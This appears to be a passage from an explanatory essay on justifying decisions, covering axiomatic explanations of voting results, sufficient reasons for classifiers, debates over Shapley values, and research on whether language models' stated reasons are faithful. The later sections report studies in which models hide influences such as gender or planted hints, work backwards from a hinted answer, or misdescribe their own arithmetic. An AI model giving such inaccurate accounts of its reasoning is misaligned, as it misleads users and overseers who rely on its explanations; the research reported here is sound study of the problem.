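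Boixel and Endriss (2020), in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, extend the idea to any list of axioms. Their system looks for a contradiction, much as the committee did with Max. It assumes that the park does not win and searches for a minimal set of axiom applications that makes this impossible. The justification consists of the axioms and a step-by-step explanation built from that set.

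They tested seven axioms on all 216 possible elections with three voters and three options. In 204 of these, one option beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote. Under the *Condorcet principle*, such an option should win, but some people find this too close to assuming the result. Without the principle, the system could still justify the same winner in 168 cases. Finding all the minimal justifications for one result took between 5 and 30 minutes. Nardi, Boixel and Endriss (2022), in *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions*, later presented an algorithm that they consider efficient enough for practical use.

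Like the proof for Max, these derivations require some disclosure. The argument for the park uses every voter's full ranking. Boixel and Endriss imagine an election committee that publishes all the ballots anonymously. Anonymity might work for a professional society, but it offers little protection to three colleagues.

### How long are the derivations?

A three-step explanation is easy to follow, but a real election might need many more steps. In *Explainable Voting* (2020), Peters, Procaccia and colleagues prove that the Borda rule's result can always be explained in a number of steps that grows at most with the square of the number of options. This bound doesn't depend on the number of voters.

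This is because the Borda result depends only on the margin between each pair of options, which is how many more voters prefer one to the other. The explanation combines simple elections whose results seem obvious into an imaginary election with the same margins, or a multiple of them. With m options there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 options have only 6 pairs, but 300 options have 44,850.

In almost every election with enough voters, the length of a Borda explanation based on these axioms must grow at least in proportion to the square of the number of options. For plurality voting, where the option with the most first places wins, the length grows only in proportion to the number of options. Peters and colleagues think explanations for the Borda rule are reasonable when a group is choosing a restaurant or a film, but hopeless for a system that allocates food donations among hundreds of charities.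 They note that a different set of axioms might allow shorter explanations.

They illustrate their method with the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, leaving out a minor candidate. The explanation for 3,352 ballots is barely longer than one for eight voters, but it isn't easy to read. It copies every ballot four times and compares the result with an imaginary election of 3,984 voters that has the same margins. A reader could check every step and still not understand how the imaginary voters relate to the Burlington election.

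### What if people reject the axioms?

The Burlington example also shows how strongly the choice of winner depends on the choice of axioms. The axioms used in the explanation imply that Andy Montroll should have won. But the city used instant-runoff voting, which elected Bob Kiss, and plurality voting would have elected Kurt Wright. The explanation would undermine a city official's defense of the actual result.

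The same can happen with the park and the library. A supporter of the library could object to step 2, arguing that the library should win outright instead of tying because it is the compromise that neither voter puts last. Cailloux and Endriss expect a given user to find only some arguments convincing. They suggest that if a user rejects a step, the system try a different argument for the same winner, and they would also let it argue for a rival.

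Even popular axioms have opponents. Cailloux and Endriss describe an election, based on an argument by Peter Fishburn, in which 101 voters rank nine options. One option beats every other head-to-head by at least 51 votes to 50, so under the Condorcet principle, it should win. But nobody ranks it first, and 19 voters rank it last. Fifty voters rank another option first, and nobody ranks that option below fifth. Many people would probably prefer the second option, but they would have to give up the Condorcet principle to defend it. Some axioms also conflict with each other. For example, no voting rule satisfies both the Condorcet principle and the full form of reinforcement, which covers electorates of any size.

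Boixel and Endriss give a partial answer by proving that the same set of axioms can never justify two different results for the same election, as long as at least one voting rule satisfies them all. Someone who wants a different winner must therefore reject an axiom or rely on different ones, which at least makes it clear what the disagreement is about. In their 204 small elections with a head-to-head winner, the system never found a justification for any other result. This offers limited reassurance, because none of the seven axioms would favour an option with few last places.

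A group could also agree on its axioms before voting. Boixel and Endriss imagine a research centre that ranks axioms by their appeal and then, for each decision, chooses the result that the best set of axioms can justify. This stops people from picking axioms that suit their favourite option. But *Axiomatic Choice* (2025) finds a flaw in a closely related method, Voting by Axioms. Suppose one axiom requires option 1 in the first election and allows options 1 and 2 in the second. Another axiom allows options 2 and 3 in the first election and requires option 3 in the second. If the group follows whichever axiom settles each election, it chooses option 1 and then option 3. Each choice is justified by one axiom but violates the other, so a sceptic who compared the two elections would notice that the group's decisions together satisfy neither axiom.

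A system can also explain a result without defending the voting rule. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (2025) looks for the smallest set of head-to-head results that guarantees the winner, which is a sufficient reason in the earlier sense. For instance, if the rule elects whichever option wins the most head-to-head contests, an option that beats all the others must win, however the others fare against each other. The paper gives fast methods for finding such sets under five rules, including Borda. This kind of explanation works well for people who accept the rule and doubt only the result, but it doesn't help someone who thinks the rule is unfair.

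*Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters, 2026) explains a result by showing how much influence each voter had. Suppose four residents vote on which two projects to fund. Three approve the park and the library, the fourth approves only the pool, and the town funds the park and the library. If each project had a price of 1 and each resident had an imaginary budget of two-thirds, the first three could pay for their two projects with nothing left over, and the fourth couldn't afford the pool. The fourth resident got nothing, but had the same budget as everyone else. If only very unequal budgets fit the result, that would be a sign of unfairness. The method works for any set of winners, including one picked by hand.

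Rival explanations are a problem here too, because many different budgets and payments can fit the same result, so Boehmer and colleagues propose axioms for the explanations themselves. They prove that one of these, a monotonicity axiom, is incompatible with three of the others. Their preferred method does not satisfy the monotonicity axiom.

These results concern what follows from which principles, but a valid derivation may not convince people. Boixel and Endriss suggested having people rate how convincing different justifications are, and Endriss invited users of an online demonstration to do so in *Automated justification of collective decisions* (2022). Such ratings would measure persuasion. To measure accountability, researchers would have to give someone the derivation for the park and see whether they could defend it to a supporter of the library.

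## Can the result of a learned classifier be explained with a guarantee?

The explanations so far all start from something people have said or decided, such as weights, comparisons, past ratings or axioms. Many recommendations have no such starting point. A bank might train a *classifier*, a program that assigns each case to a class, on thousands of old loans and use it to sort new applicants into "approve" and "reject". The numbers inside the classifier come from the training data rather than from anyone's stated preferences, but a system can still work out which facts about an applicant were enough to guarantee the result.

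These facts form a sufficient reason, which the first section described informally. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give a formal definition. Let κ(x) be the class that the classifier assigns to input x, and let v be the input we want to explain. A set S of features is sufficient if, for every possible input x,

if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v).

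A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we remove any of its features.

### Finding a reason by deletion

Suppose the bank's classifier has learned to approve everyone with a clean credit record who either owns a home or has both a steady job and a small loan request. It rejects everyone else. Nadia meets all four conditions, so it approves her. To find a sufficient reason, we start with all four features and try to delete them one at a time.

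| Feature | Could the result change without it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job | No, a clean record and a home are enough | Delete |
| Small request | No, for the same reason | Delete |
| Clean record | Yes, the classifier rejects homeowners with missed payments | Keep |
| Home | Yes, a clean record alone is not enough | Keep |

The sufficient reason is that Nadia has a clean record and owns a home. One pass is enough, because a feature we had to keep can't become unnecessary after we delete others. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes the same procedure for neural networks, where answering the question in the middle column requires a solver.

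We can delete the home first, but then we have to keep the other three features. So Nadia's clean record, steady job and small request are also a sufficient reason. It is longer than the first one, but we can't shorten it. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), most methods for neural networks look for a reason that can't be shortened, which isn't necessarily the shortest one. A bank that didn't want to advertise how much it favours homeowners could truthfully give Nadia the longer reason instead.

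Sufficient reasons are also closely related to counterfactual explanations. The classifier would have rejected Nadia if she had missed payments, if she had neither a home nor a steady job, or if she had no home and wanted a large loan. Each of these changes affects at least one feature in every sufficient reason, because any reason left intact would still guarantee approval. Marques-Silva and Huang describe how a system can use this relationship to compute all the sufficient reasons from the minimal changes, or the other way round.

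Every result has at least one sufficient reason, because fixing all the features fixes the result. The method is therefore logically sound and complete. The guarantee applies only to the classifier, though, and a later section discusses whether it gives a rejected applicant grounds for a reversal.

### Explanations based on samples

The most popular tools offer no such guarantee. LIME makes many small changes to the input, records the classifier's outputs, and fits a weighted sum to them. The weights may describe the classifier's typical behaviour near the input quite well but still be wrong about a particular case. Anchors produces an if-then rule that looks much like a sufficient reason, but the rule only has to hold for nearly all the inputs that Anchors samples. As Marques-Silva and Huang point out, such rules may be unsound.

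For example, suppose that 80% of the sampled applicants own a home and, independently, 80% want a small loan. The rule "approve anyone with a clean record and a steady job" would be right 96% of the time. It would be wrong for applicants who rent and want a large loan, and one of them could reasonably feel misled by it.

### Can Shapley values mislead?

Shapley values are more controversial for classifiers than for the additive value model. A feature's score is again an average over all possible orders, but each step now fixes one feature at its actual value and records how much this changes the classifier's average output, where the average is over all possible values of the features not yet fixed. SHAP, a very widely used tool, estimates these scores.

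*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) began a series of papers in which Huang and Marques-Silva argue that the scores can mislead people. They call a feature irrelevant if it doesn't appear in any sufficient reason for the result. One of their examples has four features, each either 0 or 1. The output is 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

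When all four features are 0, the output is 0. The only sufficient reason is that features 2, 3 and 4 are 0, so feature 1 is irrelevant. Yet feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0.172, while the others have −0.120 each. A user who ranked the features by the size of their Shapley values would put the irrelevant feature first.

This happens because the Shapley value depends partly on inputs far from the actual one. With no features fixed, 3 of the 16 possible inputs have an output of 1. Fixing feature 1 at 0 rules out eight inputs that all have an output of 0, so the average output doubles from 3/16 to 3/8. Feature 1 gets credit for this increase even though the actual output is 0.

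One could object that a user looking for causes of a 0 would ignore feature 1, because its positive sign shows it pushing the output towards 1. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that feature 1 plays no part in producing the 0 or changing it. They also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature had a larger score than a relevant one for at least one input, and in 11.7% this happened with both scores on the same side of zero. These percentages make the problem look more common than it is, because a function counts even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. Their counts imply that the first problem affects about 10% of inputs and the second about 1%.

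A two-feature example in Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva's *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) is more worrying. If feature 1 is 1, the output is always 1. If feature 1 is 0, the output is 1.5 when feature 2 is 1 and −0.5 when feature 2 is 0. When both features are 1, feature 1 alone guarantees the output. Fixing feature 1 before feature 2 raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, while fixing it after feature 2 lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. These changes cancel out, so feature 1 scores 0 even though it guarantees the output, while feature 2 scores 0.25 even though it is irrelevant.

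Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the scores measure something different. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several meanings of "irrelevant" and doesn't treat any as the correct one. In the four-feature example, feature 1 is irrelevant to what guarantees the output but relevant to a forecast, because learning that it is 0 doubles the chance of an output of 1 for someone who doesn't know the other features. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) adds that the axioms behind the scores, including the one that gives zero to a feature with no influence, apply to the averages and not to the model.

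Scientists often average the size of a feature's SHAP scores over a whole dataset and drop the feature if the result is small. This can go wrong, but Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) prove in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that it is safe if the scientists first shuffle each column of the data separately, so that the scores also cover unusual combinations of values. This result applies to a model as a whole. A score of zero for a single input still doesn't show that the feature is unimportant, as the two-feature example illustrates.

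Shapley values for models can also be defined in several ways, and *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) acknowledges that the choice of definition is open to objection. The main alternative averages only over values that tend to occur together with the fixed ones. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the two definitions agree only when the features are independent. But the features in Huang and Marques-Silva's example are independent, so the alternative would give the same scores.

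In *On Correcting SHAP Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) blame the use of average outputs, not Shapley's formula. Their 2026 paper replaces the average with a value of 1 if the fixed features are sufficient and 0 if they aren't. In the four-feature example, feature 1 then scores 0 and the others score 1/3 each. For Nadia, the clean record would score 7/12, the home 3/12, and the job and the small request 1/12 each.

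The 2026 paper also compares the two kinds of score on 11 datasets and reports essentially no correlation between their rankings, which is an exaggeration. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average agreement was 0.84 for a dataset about iris flowers and 0 for images of handwritten digits. Low agreement doesn't show which ranking is better, since the scores measure different things. The critics' measure seems more suitable for a decision maker who has to defend a single result, because it depends on what guarantees that result. Someone who wants to know how a feature affects the model's output on average may prefer the usual measure.

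### Allowing some exceptions

Sufficient reasons can be shorter if we allow exceptions. A *probabilistic sufficient reason* guarantees the result for at least a chosen share of the inputs that agree with it. If every combination of features is equally likely and we require only 60%, Nadia's clean record is enough by itself, because the classifier approves five of the eight possible applicants with a clean record.

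Fixing another feature can weaken a probabilistic guarantee, though never a strict one. In the four-feature example, 81% of all inputs have an output of 0, but fixing feature 1 at 0 lowers the share to 62.5%. If we require 80%, we don't have to fix any features, so the explanation contains no information about the input.

The deletion procedure also becomes unreliable. It would delete feature 1 and keep the other three, because deleting any one of them lowers the share to 75%, even though deleting all three raises it to 81%. The percentages also depend on how likely we think each combination is, which a bank would have to estimate from its past applicants.

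### Classifiers that can abstain

A small training set may not justify a confident classification. Willot, Destercke and Belahcene (2023), in *Les implicants premiers, un outil polyvalent pour l’explication de classification robuste*, extend sufficient reasons to classifiers with *imprecise probabilities*, which use a set of probability estimates instead of one. Such a classifier ranks one class above another only if every estimate in the set makes it at least as likely. If the estimates disagree about which class is more likely, it leaves the two unranked. Accepting only necessary preferences is cautious in the same way.

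A sufficient reason must then hold for every estimate as well as for all values of the other features. Suppose that before the bank knows anything about an applicant, the ratio of the probability of repayment to that of default is at least 2. A clean record multiplies this ratio by at least 3, and a steady job by at least 1.5. Lacking a steady job could multiply it by as little as 1/4. For an applicant with both advantages, the clean record is a sufficient reason for predicting repayment, because even without the job the ratio would be at least 2 × 3 × 1/4 = 1.5, which is above 1. More data can make reasons shorter. With less data, the bank might know only that lacking a job multiplies the ratio by at least 1/10. The ratio could then be as low as 0.6, and the reason would have to include the job.

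The calculation is this simple because the example treats features as independent within each class, as the *naive credal classifier* does. Willot and colleagues show that a computer can find sufficient reasons for this classifier quickly.

They also define reasons for doubt, which are minimal sets of feature values that guarantee the classifier can't choose between two classes. They are not sure these would help an ordinary user, who would learn only that the system could have stopped sooner without a decision. But a doctor might save a patient some tests if the results so far guarantee that the classifier will remain undecided.

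### Combinations that never occur

The definition of a sufficient reason covers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. Suppose mortgage lenders never accept people who have missed payments, so every homeowner has a clean record. Owning a home would then guarantee approval in practice. The formal method would still include the clean record in Nadia's first reason to exclude homeowners with missed payments, even though there are none, so the explanation would be true but longer than necessary.

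A system could instead check only the cases in its records. Létoffé and colleagues recommend this for complex models because it is fast. But the records can't show whether a missing combination is impossible or just hasn't come up yet. If the bank has never had an application from a homeowner with missed payments, "owns a home" will pass the check as a sufficient reason. The first such homeowner to apply will be rejected, and the guarantee will turn out to be false.

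### How hard is it to find a reason?

How hard it is to explain a result with a guarantee depends on the type of model. Létoffé and colleagues cite fast methods for several types, including linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold. To check whether some features are sufficient for the result, a system can set each of the others to the value least favourable to that result and calculate the sum once.

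*Neural additive models* are almost as convenient. They add up one learned curve per feature, much like an additive value model. For each feature, a system can calculate how far the total could fall if that feature took its worst value. It can then let features vary, starting with those that have the smallest possible falls, for as long as the result cannot change. The features that remain fixed are a shortest sufficient reason. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) compares such a reason with one from which no feature can be dropped, but which may not be the shortest.

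The problem is much harder for random forests, which combine many decision trees, and for ordinary neural networks. One difficulty is that features interact. We can free either Nadia's home or her job, but not both, so a system can't test each feature separately and combine the answers. Finding a shortest reason for a general neural network is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, according to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* Roughly, the system has to search through many possible sets of features, and checking even one set can be hard. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that calculating exact Shapley values instead is also NP-hard in general.

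### How large a model can current tools handle?

In lectures in 2024, Marques-Silva asked the standard question of whether these methods work for a highly complex model and answered, "Most likely answer: No!" Researchers have since made progress with image classifiers. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the search by calculating approximate limits on how much a network's output can change. If the classification stays the same even at those limits, the system can free a whole batch of pixels at once. The approximation never frees a pixel wrongly, but it may keep some unnecessarily, so a slower exact tool called VERIX+ finishes the search.

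They tested this on small networks that recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) or traffic signs (GTSRB).

| Network | VERIX+ alone | FAME followed by VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 seconds | 224 pixels, 14 seconds |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 seconds | 114 pixels, 34 seconds |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 seconds | 333 pixels, 9 seconds |
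| Signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 seconds | 322 pixels, 138 seconds |

These times are practical for an important decision, but the reasons are very long. A digit image has 784 pixels, so the shortest average reason in the table covers about a seventh of the image. A person could look at those pixels on a screen but couldn't check that they guarantee the result, and would have to trust the software.

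The guarantee is also much narrower than the one for Nadia's loan. It holds only if each of the other pixels changes by at most 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for signs, where the full range of brightness is normally 1. It would not apply if someone painted over part of a traffic sign. An equivalent guarantee for a loan might cover only applicants whose income was within a few per cent of Nadia's.

Boumazouza and colleagues also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of network, trained on small colour photographs. They used the approximate method because exact methods can't yet handle this type of network. The ResNet is still tiny compared with a modern language model.

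## Are the reasons a language model gives for its advice the real ones?

A large language model is far too big for the tools that compute sufficient reasons, but unlike the bank's classifier, it can write its own explanation. When asked which of two applicants to hire, it gives a name and a paragraph of reasons in the same reply. Nothing in how the model is built ensures that the paragraph describes what produced the name. The model generates both as a likely continuation of the text so far, and a plausible reason can be a likely continuation even if it played no part in the choice.

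Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called *chain-of-thought* reasoning. The steps often improve the answer and look like a record of how the model reached it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, had a language model classify 1,000 papers that involve the technique. About 22% relied on the written steps as an account of how the model works, including 14 of the 35 papers on medicine. Barez and colleagues argue that nobody should do this without further checks.

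### Changing one detail at a time

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) defines soundness and completeness in terms of the details in the question. An explanation is sound if every detail it cites as a reason affects the answer, and complete if it cites every detail that does. Researchers can test these versions of descriptive soundness and completeness without looking inside the model, by changing a detail, seeing whether the answer changes, and checking whether the explanation cited that detail.

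In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man, intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Over 100 trials, the model chose B 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the two genders and changed nothing else, it chose B only 30% of the time. The model's explanations mentioned traits and skills in more than 80% of trials and age in more than 60%, but never gender. In one trial with the original genders, the explanation for choosing B was her problem-solving, and in one with the genders swapped, the explanation for choosing A was the experience that comes with age.

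Matton and colleagues turned this idea into a general score. A second language model rewrites each question with one detail removed or altered, and the researchers measure how far the answers shift. They then calculate the correlation between the size of these shifts and how often the explanations mention each detail. A score of 1 means the two match perfectly. On 30 questions designed to provoke social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 questions from medical licensing exams, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. The margins of error are too wide for these figures to rank the models reliably, and all three models are now old.

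One of the medical questions concerns a 19-year-old woman with signs of anorexia who collapsed during cheerleading practice. The model has to choose her long-term treatment. These are three of the details in the question, with the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Detail | Effect on the answers | How often explanations mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
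| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

A doctor who read these explanations would have little reason to suspect that the patient's mental state mattered most.

The same method revealed a less obvious omission. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are at a bake sale, and the model must say which of them is incompetent. The models nearly always answered that this couldn't be determined, and the two GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, which left the question just as ambiguous, both GPT models often chose the man who was asking for help. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models decline when a question mentions social identity. If so, it was reasonable to decline, but ambiguity was at most part of the reason.

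These tests need many trials. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model's outputs vary from run to run, so a single explanation is weak evidence for or against its reasons being the real ones. The paper also notes that asking for an explanation may influence the decision.

They can also miss a reason when more than one set of reasons is sufficient. Nadia's clean record and her home guarantee her loan, but if she didn't own a home, her job and small request would secure it instead. Changing the home alone doesn't change the decision, so by Luo and colleagues' definition "a clean record and a home" would be an unsound explanation. "A clean record" would count as both sound and complete, even though a clean record alone isn't enough to get the loan.

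### Planting a hint

Other researchers add something to the question that shouldn't affect the answer. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by arranging multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. Their explanations justified whichever answer they had picked and never mentioned the pattern.

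In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models that reason at length before answering. They put a suggested answer in the question and measured how often the written reasoning mentioned it when the model had used it. The rates were about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, according to Barez and colleagues. Luo and colleagues repeated the test on two small models from 2026 and found rates of 22.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 12% for Gemma-4-12B.

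A hint that the model does not acknowledge can shape its whole argument. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem that came with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, and an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to find an intermediate value that would produce that answer.

Asking models to be candid doesn't easily fix this. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions with misleading hints. The models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in 20.7% of trials. This figure includes trials in which the model ignored the hint, so it isn't comparable with the figures above. Telling the models that somebody was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Telling them to look for hints and report them raised the figure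 to 100%, but it also reduced accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made the models follow the hints more often. They also reported hints in 68.2% of trials that had none. Mehta detected reports by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", so some of these false alarms may have been statements that there was no hint.

The models followed hints about a user's beliefs most often, 45.5% of the time. This is a concern for decision support because people who ask for advice often reveal which option they already favour.

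A model may mention a hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. Someone who read only the answers would have found the hint in about a third of cases.

### Incomplete or false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests measure only completeness. A short text can't describe everything that happens inside a large model, so leaving out the hint doesn't prove that the stated reasons are false. To test whether the written reasoning affected the answers, they took explanations that had failed the hint test and replaced the reasoning with three dots. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did.

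They also sampled many explanations for each question. With 16 explanations, the chance that at least one would mention a professor's suggestion rose to nearly 90% for one small model but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints hidden in the formatting, sampling more explanations hardly raised that chance.

Zaman and Srivastava are right to separate the two properties, but the distinction does little to help a decision maker. A hospital manager choosing a nurse will read one explanation, not 16. If gender influenced the recommendation, the manager needs to know, even if everything in the explanation is true.

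There is better evidence that explanations can be useful without being complete. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its behaviour. This held for every model tested, and for the best ones the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. But when Luo and colleagues applied the same kind of test to questions on which a hint had changed the answer, the explanations made predictions clearly worse for Gemma-4-12B and no better for Qwen3.5-9B. These questions aren't typical, because the researchers chose them for the hint's success, but they are the cases in which a decision maker most needs a warning.

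### Do the stated reasons make any difference?

Fewer studies test soundness separately. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models answer trivia questions by choosing among several films or people, each described in a short profile. Each model then named an option it had ruled out and what was missing from that option's profile, such as a date of death. Rastogi added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked again. If the stated reason was real, the model should have become more likely to choose that option.

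The missing fact changed the choice significantly more often than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did in only the first of three experiments. The clearest result was that the irrelevant sentence had more effect on the option the model had named than on one it had never mentioned, so some of the changes had nothing to do with the stated reason. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. A reader could catch this mistake by checking the profile, and larger models may make it less often. The study didn't involve real job candidates.

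Researchers can sometimes check a model's stated reason against its internal workings. Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, partly by using something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. But when the model was asked how it got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

### Making the answer fit the explanation

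Rather than making the explanation more honest, one can change the answer to fit it. Luo and colleagues' *removal wrapper* does this in three steps:

1. The language model answers the question and explains its answer.
2. A second model deletes from the question every detail that the explanation didn't credit.
3. The first model answers the shortened question without seeing the original, and the user receives this new answer and its explanation.

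In the nurse example, the first explanation doesn't mention gender, so the second model deletes that detail, and gender can't influence the final choice. This method doesn't require anyone to know in advance which details might cause bias.

On questions designed to provoke social bias, the wrapper raised Gemma-4-12B's score on a version of Matton and colleagues' measure from 0.62 to 0.82, although the margins of error overlap. It made almost no difference to Qwen3.5-9B, which tended to attribute its answers to different details each time. For the larger Qwen3.5-27B, it cut the number of hidden influences from 12 to 6.

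The wrapper addresses only completeness. If an explanation cites a detail that had no effect on the advice, the detail stays in the question and the explanation may be as unsound as before. Deleting a detail may also leave the same information elsewhere in the question. For example, an applicant's first name or the name of their school can reveal their gender.

### Letting a solver make the recommendation

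A more thorough solution is to use the language model only to translate what the user says into an explicit preference model. A solver, a program that works out exactly what follows from those preferences, then computes the recommendation, and the system takes its explanation from that computation.

Suppose a traveller types, "I'd give up the pool before I gave up breakfast, and I need wifi more than I need a low tourist tax." The language model turns this into two preference swaps: breakfast outweighs a pool, and wifi outweighs a low tax. The solver can then search for necessary preferences, as in the earlier hotel example, and justify each one with a chain of swaps or a cancellation table. This explanation is descriptively sound because it is the calculation that produced the result. The method also keeps its logical soundness and, with cancellation, its logical completeness. Once the translation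 is fixed, the traveller's gender can't affect the recommendation because it isn't part of the solver's input.

The solver can also work with a graph of arguments for and against each option. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) describe such a film recommender in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*. Arguments about the acting, the themes and the writing support or attack the claim that a film is good. Each argument has a base score, perhaps taken from reviews, and each link has a weight between 0 and 1 that can represent how much the user cares about that aspect.

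The calculation is easy to follow with invented numbers. Say that a film starts at 0.5, good acting supports it with a strength of 0.8, and weak writing attacks it with a strength of 0.6. A user who gives acting a weight of 0.5 and writing a weight of 1 has 0.4 in support and 0.6 against, a balance of −0.2. Under one of the standard rules that Yin and colleagues discuss, a negative balance removes that share of the starting score:

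0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4

If the user cared fully about acting, the balance would be 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2. A positive balance raises the score by that fraction of the gap between the starting score and 1, so the film would score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The system can truthfully say that the film scored badly because of its writing and would have scored better if the user had cared more about acting.

However, the scores are as arbitrary as the units of an additive value model, and somebody has to decide to score the acting 0.8. If a language model supplies that number, the solver will calculate correctly from an unexplained judgement.

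### Errors in translation

With a solver, most of the remaining risk is that the language model will mistranslate the traveller's remarks. Some of these mistakes are easy to notice. If the model reverses the first remark, the explanation will include "you prefer a pool to breakfast", and the traveller can correct it. An ordinary written explanation might never show the misreading.

Omissions are harder to spot. Suppose the traveller also mentions that their daughter uses a wheelchair, but the preference model has no criterion for step-free access. The solver may recommend a hotel without such access and justify it with a valid proof. The explanation would be complete with respect to the formal model, and the traveller would have to notice the omission themselves. A system could reduce this risk by listing the remarks it didn't use.

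The translation can also hide a bias. Luo and colleagues make this point about an earlier method in which the language model writes its reasoning as a program, which is then run to get the answer. The answer follows from the program, but the choice of program can depend on details that don't appear in it. In the nurse example, the model could write a program that gives the most points for problem-solving when B is the woman, and one that gives the most points for experience when A is. Both programs would calculate correctly and neither would include gender, yet the woman would score higher both times.

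An employer could prevent this trick by having the model write the program before it sees any candidates and using the same program for everyone. For advice based on a user's own words, a tester could change the user's gender or age and see whether the translation changes. This is the same test as before, but it should be easier to interpret because the tester compares two short lists of preferences instead of two essays. Yin and colleagues' experiments used synthetic graphs, so they don't show how accurately a language model would translate what people say.

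Even when fixed rules make a decision and a language model only explains it, the explanation can introduce errors. Arunkumar (2026) studied such systems in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*. In one example, a family applies for public housing in the United States. The rules exclude the family because its assets exceed $100,000 and also because it owns a suitable home. Gemma-4-12B received the rules, the application and the decision, but its explanation mentioned only the assets. The explanation was true, and the assets were a sufficient reason for the refusal. But if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, the rules would still exclude it because of the home.

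Arunkumar collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models. When a refusal had several reasons, 37% of the explanations that fully stated a correct reason left out something else the applicant would have to change. The strongest models did much better, with 92% to 99% of their explanations covering enough for a change to reverse the decision. The standard prompt partly explains the omissions, because it asked for only two to four sentences for an audit log. Asking for every rule helped all the open models that had room to improve. Arunkumar concludes that developers should build explanations of eligibility decisions from the decision rules themselves. The family would have learned about the home from a plain list of the rules that applied, although it would read less smoothly than Gemma's paragraph.

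## How can an explanation respect the decision maker's own preferences?

A list of rules can explain a housing decision because the same rules apply to every family. Someone buying a house or a watch has no such rules to follow, and a reason that matters to one buyer may be irrelevant to another. An explanation can therefore describe the system's calculation accurately and still be useless to a buyer who doesn't share the preferences it relies on.

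### Using the person's own statements

A system can avoid this by building the explanation only from what the person has said. Chains of preference swaps and cancellation tables do this without any weights. With a questionable explanation, the system asks the user to confirm a step that it can't prove. But these methods all require comparisons between options, and people often express their preferences in other ways, such as saying that they need a lift or hate a certain neighbourhood.

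*Generating Explanations to Justify Choice*, a thesis chapter that uses apartments as its main example, describes a system that accepts such statements and uses them as reasons. It rejects one apartment because the user doesn't accept its zone, even though the apartment is better than the others in many ways. The system explains a trade-off only when it can't find a simpler reason. The chapter reports a test on 113 sets of preferences that people wrote in ordinary language, with 144 options to choose from. More than half of the rejected options either had a feature the user didn't want or were no better than the chosen option in any respect, so the explanation didn't need to weigh pros against cons.

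A person's own answers can misrepresent their preferences if the question was badly chosen. Ouerdane, Maudet and Tsoukias point out in *Argumentation Theory and Decision Aiding* that asking people what music they would like to hear leaves out the option of silence. Asking how much extra they would pay for a safer device assumes that money can make up for danger, which they may not believe. If a system later quotes their answer to justify a recommendation, it may attribute to them a preference they don't hold, even though the quotation is accurate.

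### Choosing the reasons that matter to the reader

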